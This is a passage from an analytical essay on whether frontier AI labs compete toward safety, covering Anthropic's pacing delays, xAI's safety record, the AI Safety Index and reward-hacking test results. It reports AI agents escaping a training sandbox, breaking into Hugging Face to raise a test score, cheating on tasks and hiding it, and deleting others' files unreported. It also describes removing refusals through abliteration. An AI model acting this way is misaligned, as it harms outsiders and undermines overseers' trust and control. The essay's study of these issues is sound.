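Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, predates Anthropic. Chris Olah, one of the company's founders, had worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI. Anthropic helped popularize the sparse autoencoder, a method that separates a model's internal activity into pieces that people can more easily recognize. Its researchers applied the method to a small model in October 2023 and to one of its commercial models in May 2024. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 in June 2024, and Google DeepMind released a large set of sparse autoencoders that July. This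 fits Amodei's account of rivals adopting published techniques. But a group outside the big labs had published much the same approach shortly before Anthropic's first paper on it, and researchers often take up a promising method without any commercial pressure.

Anthropic and its rivals may have influenced each other's behavior specifications, the documents that set out how a lab's models should act. DeepMind wrote a list of rules for its experimental chatbot Sparrow in 2022. Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot, Claude, in May 2023, and a year later OpenAI published its Model Spec, which covered in more detail how a model should resolve conflicting instructions. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution with a much longer one that explains the reasons behind the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had also faced complaints about political bias, which would give any lab a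 reason to publish its rules. Rivals may have taken up interpretability research and behavior specifications so readily because neither has to delay a product.

A lab gives up more when it holds back a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. OpenAI had already done something similar in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. Several of Anthropic's future founders worked at OpenAI at the time.

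Rivals' behavior after Mythos is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because the US government intervened. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. By September both companies were selling models with safety routing. They may have copied each other, or both may have wanted to avoid another government ban.

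Anthropic's most recent attempt to set an example is its decision to let outsiders study the company from within. After Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of its research AI performs, how well the company can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but it limits this kind of example, because some of what outsiders would need to judge the company's risks would also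 help rivals build stronger models.

### Do customers pay for safety?

If governments caused much of the copying, Anthropic's argument depends more on the market. Rinehart (2026) makes an optimistic case for the market in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart argues that the pressure to release new models has also given labs strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend.

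His main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One AI agent holds realistic conversations with the model being tested and tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behavior, and a second model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says Petri gave the company its first alignment metric to "hill-climb on", meaning a score that engineers can improve step by step. Over 2025, the misalignment scores of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell considerably, even as the models became more capable.

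This argument has become stronger as companies hand more work to AI agents. An agent that lies about whether it finished a task, or deletes files to hide a mistake, is both badly aligned and a bad product, and the customer is the first person it harms.

There is some evidence that people outside the industry also reward restraint. Claude downloads rose after the Pentagon dispute, and investors didn't seem to mind caution either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning in November when it announced that it had delayed its next model, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). But this was one morning's trading in a volatile stock that had been public for less than two weeks, so conclusions either way would be premature.

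Falling scores don't prove that the models became safer by the same amount. A lab that trains its models with a particular test in mind may improve the score faster than the behavior. Petri also measures only what an auditor can provoke in conversation. Rinehart concedes that the trend may not hold for much more capable models, and calls xAI "a different story altogether". Since xAI was competing for many of the same customers, the market may have improved average safety in 2025 without improving safety at the worst firm.

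The larger problem is harm to outsiders. The OpenAI agents that attacked other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face was not testing the agents and had no say in how OpenAI supervised them. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will prefer the model with weaker safeguards. Even buyers who care about catastrophe can't easily buy protection from it, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster feels the same to use as a model with none, and paying for the safer model doesn't protect them from the other.

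One careless lab could cause a catastrophe alone, so there has to be some way to make unwilling companies follow safety standards, and market pressure may not do this.

### Did Anthropic make the race faster?

Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it to the public, so it did not start the contest to release chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Holding Claude back was probably the clearest case of the company giving up a commercial lead for caution.

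Since then Anthropic has often set the pace. In March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 on many standard tests. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software from a programmer's command line. OpenAI released a comparable tool in April, two months later, and Google did in June, four months later. For the safety framework, the gaps were three months and eight. Both companies may have been working on such tools already, but they released them without a summit to prompt them.

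Amodei's argument makes this hard to avoid, since he wants Anthropic near the front so that it has influence. In a footnote, however, he says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this point to argue against leading. If Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place, he argues, leading isn't worth it, because it draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. He also thinks the safety standard Anthropic is setting is still far too low, so it wouldn't be enough even if rivals copied it perfectly.

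Anthropic's recruiting also has drawbacks. Mowshowitz likes the idea of recruits telling other employers why they turned them down, but suspects that some candidates praise a responsible practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and so did Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI. Each move makes Anthropic more careful, but it takes a safety-minded person away from a rival whose models could cause the same disaster. Amodei's recruiting effect has to be large enough to make up for that loss.

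Some people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic now think neither company is safe. Jacob Coxon, who made that move, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time, points out that Anthropic's models have manipulated people on the internet, and says it was partly luck that the company hasn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

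On October 8, Bengio asked staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he says that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He would like some of these people to join organizations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, which has no shareholders to answer to. If many of Anthropic's safety staff took his advice, the company would lose what was supposed to distinguish it. Whether the industry became safer would depend on how much they had been achieving there, and outsiders have little way to tell.

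Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion. This confirmed half of the founders' argument, that a lab known for safety can succeed commercially. It also gave anyone thinking of starting a lab a strong financial reason to try. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but it still needs investors to pay for its next models.

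Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead to serve its mission, although Mowshowitz counters that it does so only sometimes. Amodei argues that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has large benefits. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

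Amodei says Anthropic didn't call for a slowdown years ago because there was no good use for the extra time in 2023. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is stronger for alignment research than for other uses of a slowdown, such as writing laws or improving security, which didn't have to wait for better models.

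Critics also question whether he means it. Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI before his September essay. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, didn't think that suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas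 (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Anthropic added a second restraint as an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the 14 days as a first step towards that.

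Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the forecasters consider a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

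Both could be right. With a six-week delay, Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over OpenAI and still hardly change when someone builds a dangerous system. The 2-to-3-day figure also doesn't measure everything the delay might achieve. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal, that helps regardless of when more capable AI arrives.

The waiting period looks more useful than the delay, at least if Anthropic keeps to it.

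| Measure | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

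The last two rows come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's estimates. They say a wait gains so little because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Even the 60-day wait gains much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

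Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be proposing that it slow to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, he revised that to 85. Lifland was more polite but also wants much more. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

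It is also unclear whether the delay is real. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a sham. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what they found. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised a similar problem in September, when Anthropic announced some earlier temporary changes of pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

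What rivals did matters more for the race to the top. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

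The dates don't support crediting Anthropic's delay with this proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested common limits at least a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI had also already slowed down, and accidents explain its pauses better than Anthropic's example does. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from the isolated system where it was being trained. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced an earlier pause in training.

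Amodei's September essay is more likely to have influenced OpenAI. He published it on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, according to Parekh. But agreeing in public committed them to little, and the idea was already circulating. In July employees of several frontier companies had published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures that asks the US government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible. It says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Given that pressure, Anthropic's delay was a real departure from the norm, though a small one.

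OpenAI proposes setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help but prefer other ways to slow the race, partly because labs could cheat. For example, they say a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text less well, so it could stay within the limit while being just as dangerous.

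Labs rarely disclose their record on this measure, but Pachocki had published OpenAI's. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's. This time Anthropic had followed OpenAI's example, within about two weeks. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) doubts that the measure can serve as the basis for a limit without other safeguards. The measure covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

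## xAI, and how newer labs score against older ones

Elon Musk founded xAI on March 9, 2023, according to AgentWiki's *xAI and Grok*, five days before Anthropic released Claude. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and had warned for years that AI could destroy humanity. Two weeks after founding xAI, he signed an open letter asking every lab to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Like Anthropic's founders, he decided to build AI despite his worries about it, but he had a different idea of what would make it safe.

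Musk argued that an AI trained to seek the truth would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. xAI has kept part of this idea, and its latest safety framework (xAI, 2026) gives the company's mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". Musk's theory of safety mainly requires that a lab not train its model to avoid uncomfortable answers, which costs little and is good advertising, while Amodei's requires expensive precautions, such as holding a model back when something looks wrong.

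When xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, it promised a "rebellious streak" and answers to questions that other chatbots refused. In August 2025 it gave its image and video generator a "spicy" setting that produced nudity. In the model card for Grok 4.6, xAI pledged never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models", at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were sending risky requests to weaker models. The pledge suggests that xAI expects customers to see its rivals' precautions as a defect, though it isn't reckless in itself, since a lab can refuse a dangerous request instead of sending it to a weaker model.

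xAI reached the frontier faster than Anthropic had. AgentWiki dates its arrival as a major competitor to Grok-2, in August 2024. In February 2025, less than two years after the company's founding, Grok 3 briefly topped a popular ranking of chatbots based on users' votes. Anthropic had needed about three years to overtake GPT-4.

### What xAI published about safety

When frontier labs release a major model, they usually publish a system card, or model card, that describes their safety tests and the results. xAI was slow to start doing this.

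| Date | Model or policy | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Grok-2 | No system card |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | No system card, but a draft safety framework |
| July 9, 2025 | Grok 4 | None at release |
| August 20, 2025 | Risk Management Framework | Final framework, and a model card for Grok 4 |
| December 30, 2025 | Frontier AI Framework | New framework, written to comply with California law |
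| April 7, 2026 | Grok 4.20 | System card |
| June 30, 2026 | Frontier AI Framework | Revised framework |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Longer model card, with tests of honesty, bias and flattery |

Other labs had sometimes published their model cards late, but xAI appeared to have skipped publishing one for Grok 4, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI, which published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) six weeks after releasing the model.

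Outside pressure also explains most of the other dates. xAI was one of the 16 developers that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework before the Paris summit, and it released its draft on the day the summit opened. It said a final version would follow within three months, but took six. In its December framework, xAI (2025) states that the document complies with California's transparency act, SB 53, which took effect two days later. xAI did move towards its rivals' practice, but a legal deadline explains the later steps better than competition does.

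The documents also leave xAI a lot of freedom. The August framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and sets numerical thresholds that xAI (2025) "may utilize". One threshold allowed xAI to release a model that lied in fewer than half of its answers on an honesty test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers more ground, including weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, such as no data on whether its models could automate AI research. They credited the framework with some useful threat modeling, but nobody at xAI had clear authority to act on it, and no procedure linked crossing a threshold to a release decision.

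xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* web page that it actively hires safety researchers, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### The antisemitic posts and the sexualized images

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Days earlier, xAI had told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company deleted posts, withdrew that instruction and apologized, blaming an update that had led Grok to echo extremist users. Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. Even so, xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

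Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI that September, later sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was not prioritizing safety, and that he worried Grok could stir up discrimination or spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Sizov, 2026, in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA). These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but they fit the reviewers' findings.

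The second episode did far more harm. Around New Year 2026, X users found that Grok would edit photos of real people to undress them or put them in revealing clothing. In a lawsuit, Virginia cites an estimate that Grok produced three million sexualized images in ten days, about 23,000 of them depicting children. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that nearly 30 percent were still publicly accessible a week later. Most of the people in the photos were not the ones using the tool. Customers have little reason to punish this kind of harm to outsiders, and some wanted the images.

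Governments reacted much more strongly than they had in July. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, British and EU regulators opened investigations, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but journalists who tested Grok weeks later still obtained sexualized images.

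The legal costs are still growing. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February. On December 1, New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as his companies, alleging that they had ignored years of warnings and that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state (MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026)). If the states win, every lab will have a stronger reason to prevent this kind of abuse. The scandal also prompted the US Senate to pass a bill in January 2026 that would let victims sue people who make such images, so a careless entrant may end up raising the legal minimum for everyone.

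### Did other labs become less careful because of xAI?

There is no clear evidence that any incumbent loosened its rules in response to xAI. The closest evidence is a Financial Times report from April 2025, two months after Grok 3, that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. The newspaper attributed this to competition from rivals including xAI, Google and Meta, so it is impossible to tell how much xAI contributed.

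In October 2025, three months after xAI launched a flirtatious animated companion, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults. Sam Altman presented the change as treating adults like adults, but OpenAI later postponed it. The big labs have since weakened their pledges to pause, and some cited competitors, which may not include xAI. None openly relaxed its rules on images of real people after seeing what Grok could do.

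This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a lab that shortened its testing to keep up with Grok would probably not say so, and outsiders rarely learn how long testing took.

xAI also hasn't always been on the side of weaker rules. Musk supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed in 2024. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, while Meta refused to sign any of it.

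### What the AI Safety Index adds

Judging whether new labs are generally less careful than old ones takes more than one company's record. The AI Safety Index is the most convenient comparison because it grades nine labs on the same evidence. For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as whether a lab tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers.

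Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator within them. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. A score of 4 is an A, 2 is a C, and 0 is an F.

| Lab | Founded | Home country | Answered survey | Grade | Score |
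|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | US | Yes | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | US | Yes | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | UK, US-owned | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta (AI lab) | 2013 | US | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | China | Yes | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | China | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2023 | US | No | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 2023 | France | No | F | 0.33 |

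The three newest labs have the three lowest scores, and the fourth newest has the highest. These scores roughly measure the composition effect of adding the newer labs.

| Labs counted | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five founded before 2021 | 1.47 | 2.28 | 0.87 |
| Those five and Anthropic | 1.67 | 2.66 | 0.87 |
| All nine | 1.27 | 2.66 | 0.33 |

Anthropic's entry raises the average by 0.20, and the three labs from 2023 then lower it by 0.40. Overall, new labs have raised the best score and lowered both the average and the worst. This calculation leaves out any effect that new labs had on the older labs' scores. If Anthropic's example led OpenAI to write a better framework, that improvement is already included in the 1.47 and isn't counted as an effect of Anthropic's entry.

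The average also counts each lab equally. OpenAI and Google each have about a billion users, so weighting the labs by use would make the newest three matter much less for everyday harms, though not for catastrophes.

### Are the new labs careless, or only secretive?

Companies that publish more tend to score better in the index, even where their practices may be no safer. The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the lowest scores. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't check what companies report about themselves.

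One way to test this is to look only at the grades for current harms, which rely mostly on benchmark results and incidents. Converted to points, they average 1.62 for the five older labs, 1.80 when Anthropic is added and 1.28 for all nine labs. The pattern is almost the same as in the full index, so secrecy alone doesn't explain it. However, the grades also reflect some policy indicators, such as how a company handles military work.

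Tests of the models' behavior show a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected results from a Stanford benchmark that measures how well models avoid behavior that laws and company policies forbid. Out of 1, OpenAI's model scored 0.93, Anthropic's 0.90, Google's 0.74 and Meta's 0.71. DeepSeek's scored 0.48 and xAI's 0.40, the lowest of the eight tested. The gaps were much smaller on a second Stanford benchmark, with xAI at 0.84 and OpenAI at 0.98, because nearly every model did well on most of its parts. The big difference was on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, where xAI scored 0.40 and Google 0.65 by the institute's figures.

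Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute says it grades companies to create reputational pressure that offsets the commercial pressure to put profit first (Future of Life Institute). Its advocacy probably makes all the grades harsher, and it may hurt labs whose leaders dismiss such risks. But personal hostility is unlikely to explain xAI's F, because Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed the open letter it organized in 2023.

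Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release open-weight models, because their customers can add whatever safeguards they need. That is a fair point about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek scores below Alibaba and Z.ai, which also release open-weight models.

Country also affects the scores, because Chinese firms developed under different rules and have less reason to publish the documents that American and European reviewers look for. Comparing labs within each country partly corrects for this. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta average 1.87. Adding Anthropic raises the average for American-owned labs to 2.07, and adding xAI lowers it to 1.78. In China, Alibaba and Z.ai average 0.88, and adding DeepSeek lowers that to 0.74. The 2023 entrants look worse in both countries, but there is only one in each, so this could easily be chance.

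The effect of a lab's wealth on its score is harder to separate from the effect of its age. The top three labs all have large revenues or a very rich parent, so they can afford teams to run safety tests and write up the results. But Meta and Alibaba can afford such teams too, as can xAI, which SpaceX now owns, and none of them is in the top three. Wealth may be necessary for a good score, but it is clearly not enough.

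### Do new labs become safer as they grow up?

If new labs are careless because they are small and rushed, they should improve as they age. Four editions of the index allow a first check of this, but they span only two years and the methods changed somewhat between editions.

| Lab | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
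| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all incumbents, improved the most. Meta came last in the first edition, which shows that an established and very rich company can be among the least careful by this measure. xAI and DeepSeek rose at first and then fell back.

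Anthropic was less than four years old when it received the highest grade in the first edition, and xAI was a little over three when it received its F. Something other than age must explain the difference, such as what the founders wanted, whom they hired and what they thought customers would pay for.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Part of this may be due to which companies answered the survey. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered it in December. By July Meta had answered, and xAI had declined for the first time. The July edition also added an indicator for major safety incidents, just after the worst one in xAI's history. xAI's fall therefore reflects a real scandal, less openness and a change of method, but the published grades don't show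 how much each contributed.

xAI does at least have a safety framework. It is one of twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that doesn't include DeepSeek or Mistral.

### How often do different labs' models cheat?

A lab's policies are only an indirect guide to how its models behave. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, which don't depend on what developers choose to disclose. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 ordinary work scenarios, several times each. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

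| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is the source of the figures for Claude and Grok and of the highest rate. It also reports that four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs. Their makers include Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot (InternetUA, 2026). Nvidia was founded in 1993 and Moonshot in 2023, so this group also mixes older and newer companies.

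xAI's result is bad, but Google's results make it hard to blame on youth. Google's worst model cheated nearly eight times as often as its best. The same company, with the same safety framework and the same grade in the index, therefore produced some of the better results and the worst one. Newer models may simply cheat less. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5, and Google's newer Gemini 4 models all did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

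Small differences in the table mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which overlaps with the ranges for several other models. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. A low rate in these scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate in others. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models a set of hacking tasks. All five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and most did not admit it when asked.

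The ranking also depends on the risk being tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI far ahead of those from Google and xAI on safeguards against dangerous misuse.

xAI says it has improved since that test in July. SpaceX introduced Grok 4.7 in September with new safeguards and claimed record scores on two tests of blocking malicious biology and hacking requests, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. The same model then cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. Both results can be right, because training a model to refuse criminals doesn't train it to be honest with its own user. But even if xAI had never existed, the highest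 cheating rate in Gray Swan's test would still be 62.8 percent, from one of the oldest labs in the industry.

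## DeepSeek, Mistral and other makers of cheap open-weight models

DeepSeek and Mistral, the two lowest scorers in the AI Safety Index, let anyone download many of their models for free. So do Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and two older Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, which make GLM and Qwen. Free downloads attract companies that want to run a model on their own machines or adapt it to their own data. The developers also sell hosted versions, usually for much less than the leading American labs charge. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it cost roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

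A model with a low price per word can still cost more per task if it needs more words to reach an answer. The US government tests models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But by the following spring, CAISI (2026) had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

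A downloaded model runs without its developer's filters. Users can also remove its trained refusals by training it further or by finding and erasing the internal signal behind them, a technique called "abliteration". Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so the US government could not have taken GLM-5.2 off the market as it did Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

Open weights also help safety researchers. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own servers, which it could not have done with Claude or GPT. But researchers can't tell from the weights what data the developer used or what tests it skipped.

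Mistral's first model was an early example of an open release made with little care. In September 2023, five months after it was founded, the company published the model through a file-sharing link and acknowledged that it had no moderation mechanisms.

### DeepSeek R1 and how the incumbents responded

Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023. On January 20, 2025, the company released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, at less than 4 percent of o1's price. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to the encyclopedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day.

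OpenAI's response is the best documented. On January 27 Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, which gave free users a reasoning model for the first time and cost developers 63 percent less than o1-mini. OpenAI had already planned to release o3-mini around the end of January, so R1 doesn't explain the date, but it may have affected the price. On February 2 OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that writes long reports from web sources, but didn't publish its system card until February 25. If R1 led OpenAI to launch deep research sooner, it also reduced transparency somewhat, but OpenAI hasn't linked the launch to R1.

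R1 also made OpenAI more open. DeepSeek showed users R1's full reasoning, while OpenAI had hidden most of o1's. Altman credited R1 when he promised a more detailed view of OpenAI's models' reasoning, and OpenAI provided one within a week. He also said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It had postponed the release for more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. DeepSeek had published nothing as thorough. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models and found that it added little to the biological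 risk those models already posed, which contributed to the decision to release it. The Chinese models therefore made OpenAI's release easier to justify.

The other incumbents' responses are harder to trace to R1:

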